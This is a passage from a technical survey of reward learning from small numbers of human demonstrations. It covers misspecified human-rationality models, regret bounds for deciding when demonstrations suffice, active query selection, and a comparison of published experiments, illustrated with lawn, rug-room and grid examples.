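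Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model is, and so gives them more control over the outcome. In their building task, a literal robot that gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3 never builds it, but a pragmatic robot builds it whenever the person puts a block at the side.

A literal person doesn't follow this convention, however. Someone who wants the tall shape has two equally good first moves, and half the time they put their block at the side. The pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. If 20% of people want the wide shape and both robots always make their best reply, the average rewards are:

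| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Literal person | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The order is again the one Milli and Dragan proved. But if more than a third of people want the wide shape, the two robots make the same replies.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument is therefore about what a person can achieve, while Milli and Dragan's is about average payoff. The distinction matters most to people with unusual goals, such as the wide shape in this example. Someone who wants the more common tall shape has to learn which block to place first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not test their method with real people or simulated literal ones, so their work does not show how often people would place the right block without instruction.

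### Overestimating how rational people are

Literal and pragmatic robots both need a value for β, and a robot that sets it too high treats a mistake as stronger evidence than it is. On the lawn with all three candidates, suppose a person with weights (1, 0) takes B by mistake. The robot then gives the true weights a probability of 20% if it assumes β = 1, but only 3% if it assumes β = 3.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They simulated people on grids of coloured squares, with rewards linear in the colours and five demonstrations for each inference. When the people were very noisy, a robot that always assumed β = 1 had much higher regret than one that had estimated β from the same people's behaviour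 under known rewards. Assuming too low a β did much less harm. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood under any β, and a low β only leaves the posterior more spread out. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

The same asymmetry appears in the lawn example even with unlimited walks. A robot that assumes β = 3 for people with β = 1 eventually becomes certain of (1, −1), whichever of the three candidates is true. Those weights make A and B equally good, so they explain a mixture of choices without requiring many mistakes. A robot that instead assumes β = 1 for people with β = 3 settles on the right candidate every time.

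This seems to contradict *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), which proves that a wrong β does no harm when the robot knows the person's whole policy. As Villin and colleagues also explain, a wrong β then only rescales the inferred reward, and rescaling doesn't change which policies are better. For example, a robot that assumes β = 3 can perfectly explain the choices of a person with weights (1, 0) and β = 1 by inferring (1/3, 0). In the lawn example, the robot can't rescale the reward because all three candidates give time a weight of 1. A handful of demonstrations also doesn't reveal the whole policy, so β determines how far each demonstration can move the robot from its prior.

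Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who steered with slippery controls. Each person gave five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. To infer each reward, the robot used a β estimated from the demonstrations for the other four, and this gave better inferences than assuming β = 1. Such a calibration would be harder to arrange for a household robot, since it requires people to act on preferences that aren't their own.

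### Neglected and missing features

People can also be careful about one aspect of a task while neglecting another that matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. A standard robot infers that distance from the laptop hardly matters.

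Their model gives each feature its own β, so the probability of a trajectory τ with feature counts φ(τ) is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its βᵢ is zero and every weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The person then behaves just like someone who paid attention to the laptop but didn't care about it.

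Merker and colleagues look for features the demonstrator neglected by comparing how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated trajectories that do or don't optimise it. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. Up to five further demonstrations of the features it asked about generally improved its reward estimate more than demonstrations of randomly chosen features did.

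Twelve people then gave additional demonstrations to a real robot arm. The researchers had told them in advance that all four features mattered. When the robot correctly named the neglected feature, the reward it achieved rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. The effects were small, but they suggest that additional demonstrations don't help if people keep neglecting the same feature.

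A feature may also be missing from the robot's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) detects this by estimating β separately for each candidate θ. If β is low for all of them, the person's behaviour looks like a series of mistakes under every reward the robot considers, which suggests that they care about something the robot can't represent. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a threshold for β, below which the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

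This warning can fail if a known feature is correlated with the missing one. Suppose the person goes around the rug only because a baby is asleep next to it. A robot with a feature for the rug but none for the baby can explain every walk by a dislike of rugs, and it becomes more confident in this explanation with each walk. If someone later moves the rug, the robot will walk right past the baby. The same problem occurred with a robot arm in the 2020 paper, where demonstrations about a missing feature could look like evidence for a correlated one.

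### Biases that more data do not remove

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but a person's mistakes can be systematic. Someone who wrongly believes that furniture blocks the upper row of the room will cross the rug every day, even with a rug weight of −5. The robot concludes that the weight is probably above −1.71, and becomes more certain as it sees more walks.

Villin and colleagues (2026) analyse people who behave exactly as if they had a slightly different reward. The robot learns that other reward, and no number of demonstrations removes the bias. In a new environment, a robot using the learned reward does as well as the person would with the same mistakes, apart from the usual estimation error.

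Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the robot's model of people can, in the worst case, make its estimate of θ very wrong. For any data set in a task with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose true θ differs from the estimate by a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set, so it is unlikely to occur in practice.

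They also give a condition that rules out such cases: the log probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures the curvature, and θ is identifiable. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, so a more accurate model lowers this bound. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

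Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. In each case, a small error in the robot's model of the person led to a small error in its estimate of θ. They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, where θ was the position of the landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model from a near-optimal pilot towards one that imitated the participants, its estimate of θ improved steadily.

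Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure error by how differently the inferred reward and the true reward rank policies, and they let the robot consider every possible reward function. Under these conditions, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that a small error in the observed policy leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead the robot to infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

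The result for the discount factor holds because adding γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so whether this term is present cannot be inferred from behaviour. If the robot assumes γ₁ and the person uses γ₂, their versions of the term differ by (γ₁ − γ₂)Ψ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because Ψ can be.

Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems. Using only the two features in the rug room avoids the problem with the discount factor, because they can't express such a Ψ. If the coffee is worth 10, a person with γ = 0.89 starts going around the rug at a weight of −1.85. A robot that assumes γ = 0.90 puts the boundary at −1.71, so its error is only 0.14.

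Estimating β can compensate for some biases. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it lowered regret when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, regret was often much higher than for a robot that knew the actual bias.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors assumes the person's policy is fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. The distinction matters especially for small data sets, because a person's first few attempts at an unfamiliar task may be unusually poor evidence of what they want.

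### A prior that excludes the truth

If the robot gives a reward a prior probability of zero, that probability stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose the robot on the lawn considers only (1, −1) and (1, −2), and the person doesn't mind grass at all. The person takes A nearly every day, and the robot becomes certain of (1, −1). If a short cut later saves 4 units of time and crosses 5 units of grass, it is worth 4 to the person, but the robot values it at −1 and doesn't take it. Even a robot that expects the person to teach it can't learn weights it has ruled out.

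*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a more serious version, in which the error is in the reward function itself. The function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. The robot has the correct prior over θ but doesn't consider that the function might be wrong. In one of the paper's games, this makes the person's expected reward negative whatever they do.

A robot that gives every plausible reward some probability can recover, but it may need many demonstrations. If the robot on the lawn gives (1, 0) a prior of 1% and (1, −1) the other 99%, and assumes β = 1, the person has to take A eleven times in a row before the robot considers (1, 0) more likely.

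## Deciding whether the demonstrations are enough and what to ask for next

If a robot needs eleven demonstrations to give up a wrong belief, it shouldn't start work after three. But the robot can't measure its regret, because regret depends on the true θ, which it doesn't know. It can only compute an upper bound, and the available bounds differ greatly in how many demonstrations they require.

### A guarantee for the worst case

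One early bound holds even if the robot never finds the true θ. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the robot averages the feature counts of the demonstrated trajectories and searches for a policy with nearly the same counts. Since return is feature counts times θ, such a policy gets nearly the same return as the demonstrator, whatever θ is.

With only a few trajectories, the average may be far from the demonstrator's expected counts. Abbeel and Ng prove how many trajectories are enough. Suppose there are k features, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's policy is worth at most ε less than the demonstrator's if the number of trajectories m satisfies

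m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ).

With four features, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is 5.08, so the robot needs about 1.6 million trajectories. This is a strict standard, because ε is in units of reward and a policy can be worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) = 20. With ε = 2, a tenth of that maximum, the formula still gives 4,060 trajectories.

The formula requires even more demonstrations for the rug room. Dividing the weights (10, −2) by 12 makes their absolute values sum to 1 and shrinks the difference between the two routes to 0.0218. Guaranteeing a loss no larger than that requires about 3.7 million walks, although a single step up by a perfect demonstrator shows which route they prefer. The bound is this loose because averaging feature counts ignores what the person could have done instead, and because the bound must hold for every θ, including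 those that the demonstrations make very unlikely.

In return, the guarantee requires no prior and no β. It holds even if the demonstrator is bad at the task, because the robot only has to do about as well as the demonstrator.

### Regret under each plausible reward

A robot with a posterior can concentrate on the rewards that fit what it has seen. Brown and Niekum proposed a bound of this kind in their 2017 paper, and Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a rule for when to stop:

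1. Draw N samples of θ from the posterior, using a method such as PolicyWalk.
2. Choose the policy to assess. Trinh and colleagues use the best policy for the most probable θ, but any policy will do.
3. For each sample, compute the policy's regret as if that θ were the true one.
4. Divide by the regret of a policy that acts at random.
5. Sort the results and find the value that, say, 95% of them don't exceed. In finance, this is the *value-at-risk*.
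6. Move a few places further up the list, to allow for the limited number of samples.
7. Stop if the result is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

Step 4 gives the *normalised regret* of a policy π:

(V*(θ) − V_π(θ)) / (V*(θ) − V_random(θ)),

where V* is the value of the best policy for θ. It is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one that is no better than random. Multiplying θ by 10 multiplies both differences by 10, so the units cancel.

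Step 6 is necessary because the quantile of a sample can be too low by chance. Each sample falls below the true 95% quantile with probability 0.95, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution. With α = 0.95 and z = 1.645, the entry at position

j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

is an upper bound on the true quantile with about 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples, this is the 961st entry instead of the 950th, and with 100 samples it is the 99th instead of the 95th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest entry isn't safe enough. The formula treats the samples as independent, but successive steps of PolicyWalk are nearly identical, so Brown and Niekum keep only every twentieth step.

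### When can the robot on the lawn stop?

In the lawn example with three candidate weight vectors, the robot assumes β = 1 and sees the person take route B every time. The most probable weights are (1, −2), so the robot plans to take B as well. Route B is optimal under (1, −2) and (1, −1). Under (1, 0), B earns 1, route A earns 2, and a random choice earns 1 on average, so the normalised regret of B is 1.

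| Walks along B | Probability of (1, 0) | 95% quantile of normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 11% | 1 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0 |

The robot can stop after four walks if it uses 1,000 samples, because about 25 of them will be (1, 0) and the margin in step 6 allows up to 39. With 100 samples, the margin allows only one, so the robot will usually ask for a fifth walk.

Four walks are enough for the lawn but not for the larger garden, where a short cut saves 9 units of time and crosses 5 units of grass. A robot that acts on (1, −2) stays on the pavement there, which is a mistake if either of the other two candidates is correct. After four walks, those two still have a combined probability of 24%, and it takes ten walks to bring that below 5%. The robot should therefore calculate its regret for the place where it will work.

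### How tight the bounds are

Brown and Niekum tested the value-at-risk bound in 200 random worlds of 81 squares with eight features. The demonstrations were perfect trajectories of 100 steps. For comparison, they used a later worst-case bound by Syed and Schapire, which in general needs fewer trajectories than Abbeel and Ng's. Both bounds are in the same units here, without normalisation:

| Trajectories | Value-at-risk bound | Worst-case bound |
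|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

No policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, so the worst-case bounds are uninformative. They would need 23,146 trajectories to reach 0.94, which the value-at-risk bound reaches after one. The value-at-risk bound was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues similarly compare the 1.6 million trajectories from Abbeel and Ng's formula with their own threshold of 0.1. But their threshold is a fraction of the gap between random and optimal behaviour, while ε in the formula is an amount of reward, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.

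The Bayesian bound can also rank existing policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the robot a single demonstration of a driver who avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They computed bounds for three policies. A safe policy that prefers the right-hand lane got the lowest bound (0.85), one that ignores other cars came next (1.09), and one that tries to hit them came last (2.44). A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because its lane counts differed most from the demonstrator's and collisions were too rare to outweigh that difference.

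### Stopping in practice

Trinh and colleagues first tested their rule in a 5 × 5 world with four features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair from a randomly chosen state. The bound was appropriately high after one or two pairs and close to zero within five or six. It stayed above the true regret in almost every world.

They then compared the rule with two simpler ones from supervised learning. One stops when the robot's policy hasn't changed over several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with all of those. The four tasks were a grid world, a driving simulator, a spacecraft landing and a robot avoiding lava.

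The rule that waited for a stable policy often stopped too soon, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. Checking against held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as the regret bound but needed more demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the extra demonstrations made up at least 25% of its total. In the two tasks with continuous states, the regret bound needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

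Even with these savings, a handful of demonstrations isn't always enough. Trinh and colleagues also tried a rule that stops when the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by a chosen percentage. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot needed an action from 67% of the states, and they report that it needed about as many under the regret rule. By comparison, six pairs in the 5 × 5 world cover at most 24% of the squares.

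People taught more efficiently than the simulated demonstrators. Eleven participants gave state-action pairs in the grid and driving tasks until the robot told them to stop, without knowing which rule it was using. They then rated the robot's policy from 1 to 5.

| | Regret bound | Stable policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
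| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of states are statistically significant, but the differences in ratings are not. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the participants chose informative states, whereas the simulated demonstrators chose theirs at random. This fits the evidence that people change their demonstrations when they want to teach, though the study didn't test this explanation directly.

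### What the guarantee assumes

"95% confident" here means a posterior probability of 95%, so the guarantee holds only if the robot has the right features, a reasonable prior and a suitable β, and can plan in the environment. A robot that infers that a person dislikes rugs, when the person was actually concerned about a sleeping baby, will still be confident that its regret is low.

Brown and Niekum tested a demonstrator that took a random action 20% of the time. When the robot assumed β = 50, which was too high, the bound was often lower than the true regret. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the one based on feature counts. In Trinh and colleagues' test with noisy demonstrations, the rate of false "enough" signals stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. About 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal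 in the grid task, and 8% in the driving task.

A quantile also doesn't show how bad the remaining cases are. After four walks on the lawn, the bound is zero, but there is still a 2.5% chance that the robot has chosen a route no better than random. If a mistake could injure someone, the designer might use a 99% quantile or average the worst cases instead.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for a particular demonstration instead of waiting for the person's next one. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the robot names a state, and the person shows one action or a whole trajectory from there.

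An obvious choice is to ask for a demonstration in the state where the robot is least sure what the person would do. The first active method did this, and *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) describes it as a forerunner of its own method. A simple measure of the robot's uncertainty is the *entropy* of the predicted action, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

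But a choice can be unpredictable because the person doesn't care which option they pick. Suppose the robot on the lawn hasn't seen any walks yet. It can ask the person to cross the lawn or to pick one of three identical gravel paths. The entropy of the person's choice is 1.46 bits for the lawn and 1.58 bits for the gravel, so a robot that picks the request with the higher entropy asks about the gravel and learns nothing.

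*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can stop learning altogether. One corner of the paper's grid world is a jail that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses uniformly at random. Under an earlier method by Kweon and colleagues, which sums the action entropy along the expected trajectory, the learner keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail.

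*Information gain* corrects this by subtracting the part of the entropy that would remain even if the robot knew θ. For the lawn, that part averages 1.36 bits over the three candidates, so the robot can expect to learn 0.10 bits about θ from one walk. For the gravel, that part is the full 1.58 bits, so the gain is zero.

A robot that maximises information about θ may ask about things it doesn't need to know. If it will only work in the first rug room, it gains no reward by learning whether the rug weight is −2 or −200. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) therefore proposes ActiveVaR, a method that chooses queries by value-at-risk. For each state, ActiveVaR computes the 95% quantile of the regret from starting there and following the current policy. The robot asks about the state with the highest quantile and stops when no state's quantile exceeds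 a threshold.

One example is a grid with squares of four colours. After one demonstration, the entropy method and ActiveVaR both select the same square in the bottom right for the next one. The entropy method then selects another square next to a blue one. But a person starting anywhere along the right edge has to cross blue, so more demonstrations from there can't change the robot's policy. ActiveVaR instead selects a square next to a yellow one, where the person has a choice.

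Value-at-risk can also point to the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues note that the regret from a starting state may come from a decision much later on the route. If the robot asks for a single action at the front door, it won't learn how the person would cross the kitchen.

Their own method, PAC-EIG, looks for information about the decisions themselves. For each state s and alternative action a, it considers how much better a might be than the action the robot would take:

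max(0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π(s))).

The robot classifies each of these losses as zero, less than ε(1 − γ), or larger. It then asks for a trajectory from the state where it expects to learn the most about which class each loss belongs to. The limit is ε(1 − γ) because losing that much at every step adds up to ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. So if all the losses are below the limit with probability 1 − δ, the policy's total regret is below ε with at least that probability.

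Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee when the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Melo and Lopes had already proved that, under suitable conditions, their method's error falls exponentially with the number of queries. Their method selects from a finite list of rewards and treats all wrong actions in a state as equally likely.

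### A benchmark against a good teacher

Brown and Niekum tested how close active queries come to ideal teaching by comparing them with the demonstrations that Set Cover Optimal Teaching selects when given the true θ. They used 100 random worlds, each with 100 squares and ten features. Each query produced one optimal trajectory from the chosen state, and the robot then acted on the θ it considered most probable.

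For the first few queries, entropy, information gain and value-at-risk performed about equally well. Later, entropy did no better than picking states at random, while the other two improved faster. Brown and Niekum conclude that value-at-risk queries came close to the teacher's choices. So if the person will give only two or three demonstrations, the choice between these methods may matter little, at least in worlds like these.

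Trinh and colleagues found that value-at-risk queries modestly help a robot that also decides when to stop. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot needed demonstrations from about 13% fewer states than with random queries, and it judged when to stop just as accurately.

When methods learn about equally well, computing time can determine which one to use. Brown, Cui and Niekum also tested *critique queries*, in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts. With 48 features on an 8 × 8 grid, a method based on information gain learned more from each critique than ActiveVaR did. But it took 866 seconds to choose each query, longer than most people would wait, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

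### Good questions need honest uncertainty

A robot that is wrongly certain about the reward has no reason to ask for more demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 paper on Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) tested queries in random grid worlds, using information gain about the reward to choose up to 30 starting states and collecting a five-step trajectory from each. QVIRL's queries were nearly as useful as those based on samples from ValueWalk, a slower but more accurate method. A third method, AVRIL, has a far too narrow posterior. It did much worse and stopped improving after ten queries.

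QVIRL also makes active learning practical in larger tasks, because it keeps a distribution over Q-values that the query rules can use directly. In the spacecraft task, the robot began with one trajectory. For each query, it chose one of 100 candidate states and saw ten steps of expert control from that state. Choosing queries by information gain or ActiveVaR worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

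### Asking by changing the situation

All these queries are limited to states within a fixed environment, so they can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere in it. A robot that shares the environment with the person may be able to change the environment itself.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study this case in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the person sees it and responds. The robot's policy is part of the person's environment, so by choosing a policy the robot chooses the environment the person acts in.

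Suppose the robot in the rug room can move furniture to lengthen the way around. If the coffee is worth 10 and the person never makes mistakes, each layout tests a different rug weight:

| Steps in the way around | The person goes around if the rug weight is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −3.10 |
| 8 | −4.22 |

A person with a rug weight of −2 walks around the rug in the first layout and across it in the second. These two walks show that the weight is between −3.10 and −1.71.

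Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot can create any transition function, some policy leads the person to respond in a way that identifies the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. The right policy depends on the true reward, so the robot can't pick it in advance, but it can check whether a guess is right in a single episode. The theorem also requires the person to respond optimally and the robot to see the person's whole policy, not just one trajectory.

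Few robots have that much control, and the practical algorithm doesn't require it. In each episode, the robot picks a reward at random from those consistent with every response so far and follows the best policy for it. If the guess is wrong, the person's response may rule it out. The average regret falls to zero over time, provided that the person's responses also distinguish rewards that lead to bad joint behaviour.

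In one test environment, the person steered a cart through a 7 × 7 maze towards three rewards whose locations the robot didn't know. At each step, the robot could open two of the four doors around the cart. After a few episodes, its regret was well below that of a robot that had seen only the person's response to its first policy.

The advantage remained when the robot saw only trajectories and didn't know the β of the Boltzmann-rational person. More trajectories in the same environment improved the reward estimate, but trajectories in new environments improved it much more. The results are averages over five and ten runs with simulated people.

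The person in this model responds to the robot's current policy without considering what the robot will learn, so the robot has to create informative situations itself.

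## How the small-data experiments compare

Nine experiments from 2016 to 2026 tested how much a robot can learn from little evidence. No two used the same combination of task, amount of data and measure.

| Experiment | Features or candidate rewards | Demonstrations | People | Demonstrator the robot expects | Estimate | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) | 3 or 10 features | 1 trajectory | Simulated | Literal, noisy | Point estimate | Regret; KL divergence; distance between rewards | Teaching helped on all three |
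| Brown and Niekum (2019), teaching sets | 8 features | About 17 state-action pairs | Simulated | Literal, β = 100 | Most likely θ | Regret; wrong actions | 0.7% wrong actions, 10.1% with random pairs |
| Brown and Niekum (2019), ball sorting | 5 features | 10-step trajectories, one at a time | Simulated | Pedagogic or literal, β = 100 | Most probable θ | Lost reward; wrong actions | Expecting a teacher saved demonstrations |
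| Malik and colleagues (2018) | 2 to 5 recipes in the pilot | 1 action before the robot replies | Simulated; 12 real | Pedagogic or literal | Full posterior | Share of meals right | Pragmatic robot clearly better with people only at 5 recipes |
| Milli and Dragan (2019) | 8 candidates | 1 trajectory | 60 real; simulated | Pedagogic or literal | Posterior, then its peak | Accuracy | Pragmatic robot won only in simulation |
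| Trinh and colleagues (2024) | 4 features (grid), 5 (driving) | State-action pairs until the robot says stop | Simulated; 11 real | Literal, noisy | Posterior samples, then the peak | Normalised regret; F1; states shown | People had to show 22–25% of states |
| Mandyam and colleagues (2023), KD-BIRL | 3 learned features | Under 1,000 state-action pairs, plus 4 earlier tasks | Simulated | Similar to earlier people with similar θ | Full posterior | Regret | Lower than or similar to AVRIL's |
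| Bajgar and colleagues (2026), QVIRL | 64 squares | 5 trajectories of 5 steps | Simulated | Literal, β = 2 | Approximate posterior | Coverage; distance from sampled posterior; return | Far closer to the sampled posterior than AVRIL |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) | 2 goals | 1 action | Simulated | Pedagogic | Full posterior | Belief in the right goal | One action can settle the goal |

Almost every row reports an improvement, but the sizes of these improvements can't be ranked against each other.

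### What counts as one demonstration

"Few" can mean a single block in the building task or nearly a thousand treatment decisions in the sepsis simulator. Comparing counts in different units can also mislead, because five trajectories of five steps contain 25 state-action pairs, which is more data than 17 pairs.

Decisions along one trajectory often repeat the same information, so counting every decision doesn't solve the problem. On the grid with the grey square, the best teaching walk starts in the upper right and takes four steps. The first step, down instead of left across the grey, implies both half-spaces that define the behavioural equivalence class. For a teacher who knows the whole policy, the other three steps add no constraint. Seventeen pairs from all over a grid can therefore provide much more information than 17 consecutive steps.

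Brown and Niekum drew 20 random pairs for their comparison, but their results table lists an average of 17.7. They probably left out duplicates, since 20 random draws from 81 squares include 17.8 different squares on average. Trinh and colleagues also count each state once. This is reasonable if the person never errs, but if the robot allows for mistakes, a second identical choice is further evidence, which a count of different states omits.

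The counts of new demonstrations also exclude what the robot knew beforehand. KD-BIRL had learned from four earlier tasks, and QVIRL's prior matched the distribution of the true rewards. A household robot with neither advantage would probably need more data than those rows show.

### Measures that disagree

Suppose a person on the lawn has weights (1, −1.1), so route A is worth 0.9 to them and route B is worth 1. One robot infers (1, −0.9) and another infers (1, −5). With β = 1 for the predicted walks, they score as follows:

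| Inferred θ | Distance between rewards | KL divergence from the true predictions | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| (1, −5) | 3.9 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |

The first robot predicts the person's walks far better than the second, but it takes the wrong route, while the second loses no reward. Both robots would fail on accuracy, as Milli and Dragan use the term, because neither picked the true weights.

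Normalising also changes how serious an error looks. The first robot loses only 0.1, but this is 27% of the gap between the best route and a random choice. Trinh and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and this robot would fail the two strictest.

The 2016 experiment shows that such disagreements are common. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues checked whether their three measures moved together by computing *Cronbach's alpha*, a statistic that comes from questionnaire research. It approaches 1 when several scores rise and fall together, which suggests that they measure the same thing. For k scores on a common scale with average correlation r,

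α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The three measures had an alpha of 0.47. If they were first put on a common scale, their average correlation was only about 0.23. For comparison, Malik and colleagues found alphas between 0.69 and 0.89 for the questionnaire scales in their pilot and called the 0.69 "questionable".

Because of the low alpha, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed each measure separately. The robot learned better from the instructive demonstrator on all three, with F statistics above 962. Given the number of simulated rewards, these values imply that the average advantage was at least roughly one standard deviation of the paired differences. The measures were much more consistent about which demonstrator was better than about which rewards the robot had learned well.

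The meaning of regret depends on which policy the researchers score. Mandyam and colleagues draw a reward from the posterior and score the best policy for it, while Trinh and colleagues score the policy for the most probable reward. In the lawn example, the posterior after one walk along B was 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46 for grass weights of 0, −1 and −2. If the true weight is −2, a robot that acts on the posterior mean or the most probable weights takes B and has no regret. A robot with the same posterior that acts on a random draw from it sometimes takes A, and its expected regret is about 0.37 if it breaks ties evenly.

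Raw regrets also depend on the scale of θ. Trinh and colleagues make the squared weights sum to 1, while Brown and Niekum's earlier bounds make the absolute weights sum to 1. With eight equal weights, every weight and regret is 2.83 times larger under Trinh and colleagues' convention. For the same reason, the β values alone (100 in the teaching-set experiment and 2 in the QVIRL test) don't show which demonstrator was more reliable.

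Trinh and colleagues' other main measure, the *F1 score*, judges the robot's decision to stop rather than the reward it earns:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP counts the times the robot correctly signals that it has enough demonstrations, FP the times it signals this too early, and FN the times it requests more when its regret is already low enough. A robot can score well with mediocre behaviour if it correctly detects that this behaviour meets the chosen threshold.

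The papers also report different kinds of error margins. Trinh and colleagues give standard errors, and Milli and Dragan give 95% confidence intervals. One entry in Malik and colleagues' table is 0.409 ± 0.49. The 0.49 matches the standard deviation of individual successes and failures, so it doesn't show how precise the average is.

### A point estimate in a theory about posteriors

The robot in the 2016 experiment acted on a single fitted estimate of θ instead of the posterior mean, so the experiment tested the teaching rule but not the full solution of a CIRL game.

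The choice of estimator could matter most for the literal demonstrator. If a person spends all four minutes at the window, the maximum entropy model can match their feature counts only by giving the window an infinitely higher reward than everything else. A prior or limit on the weights has to keep the estimate finite, and the result then depends on that prior or limit. A posterior would instead keep a range of plausible weights. Part of the literal demonstrator's disadvantage may therefore come from the robot's estimator, although the experiment can't show how much.

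### When simulated people fit the model

The robot's task is easiest when the simulated person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts. The QVIRL and ball-sorting tests both came close to this. In the QVIRL test, the robot was given the demonstrator's β, and in the ball-sorting test, the teacher and the robot used the same algorithm. KD-BIRL's results also depend on good demonstrations in the earlier tasks, and Mandyam and colleagues expect less accurate likelihoods if those demonstrations are poor.

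In the 2016 experiment, the teacher had a correct model of how the robot learned, but the robot's algorithm didn't account for being taught. This makes the result more encouraging than one from a simulation where both sides model each other correctly, though real teachers don't know the robot's algorithm that well.

Malik and colleagues tested every combination of four kinds of simulated people and four robots, each of which modeled the person as one of those kinds. The results give a rough idea of how much a correct model helps. Matched pairs made the right meal 79% of the time on average, and mismatched pairs 72%. The robot that modeled the person as noisy and literal, the usual assumption in Bayesian IRL, had the lowest average across the four kinds, at 66%. The other three robots each averaged 76% or 77%.

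That average weights teachers and literal people equally. Among noisy people, a robot that expected a noisy teacher is a better choice than one that expected a noisy literal person if more than about 26% of them teach.

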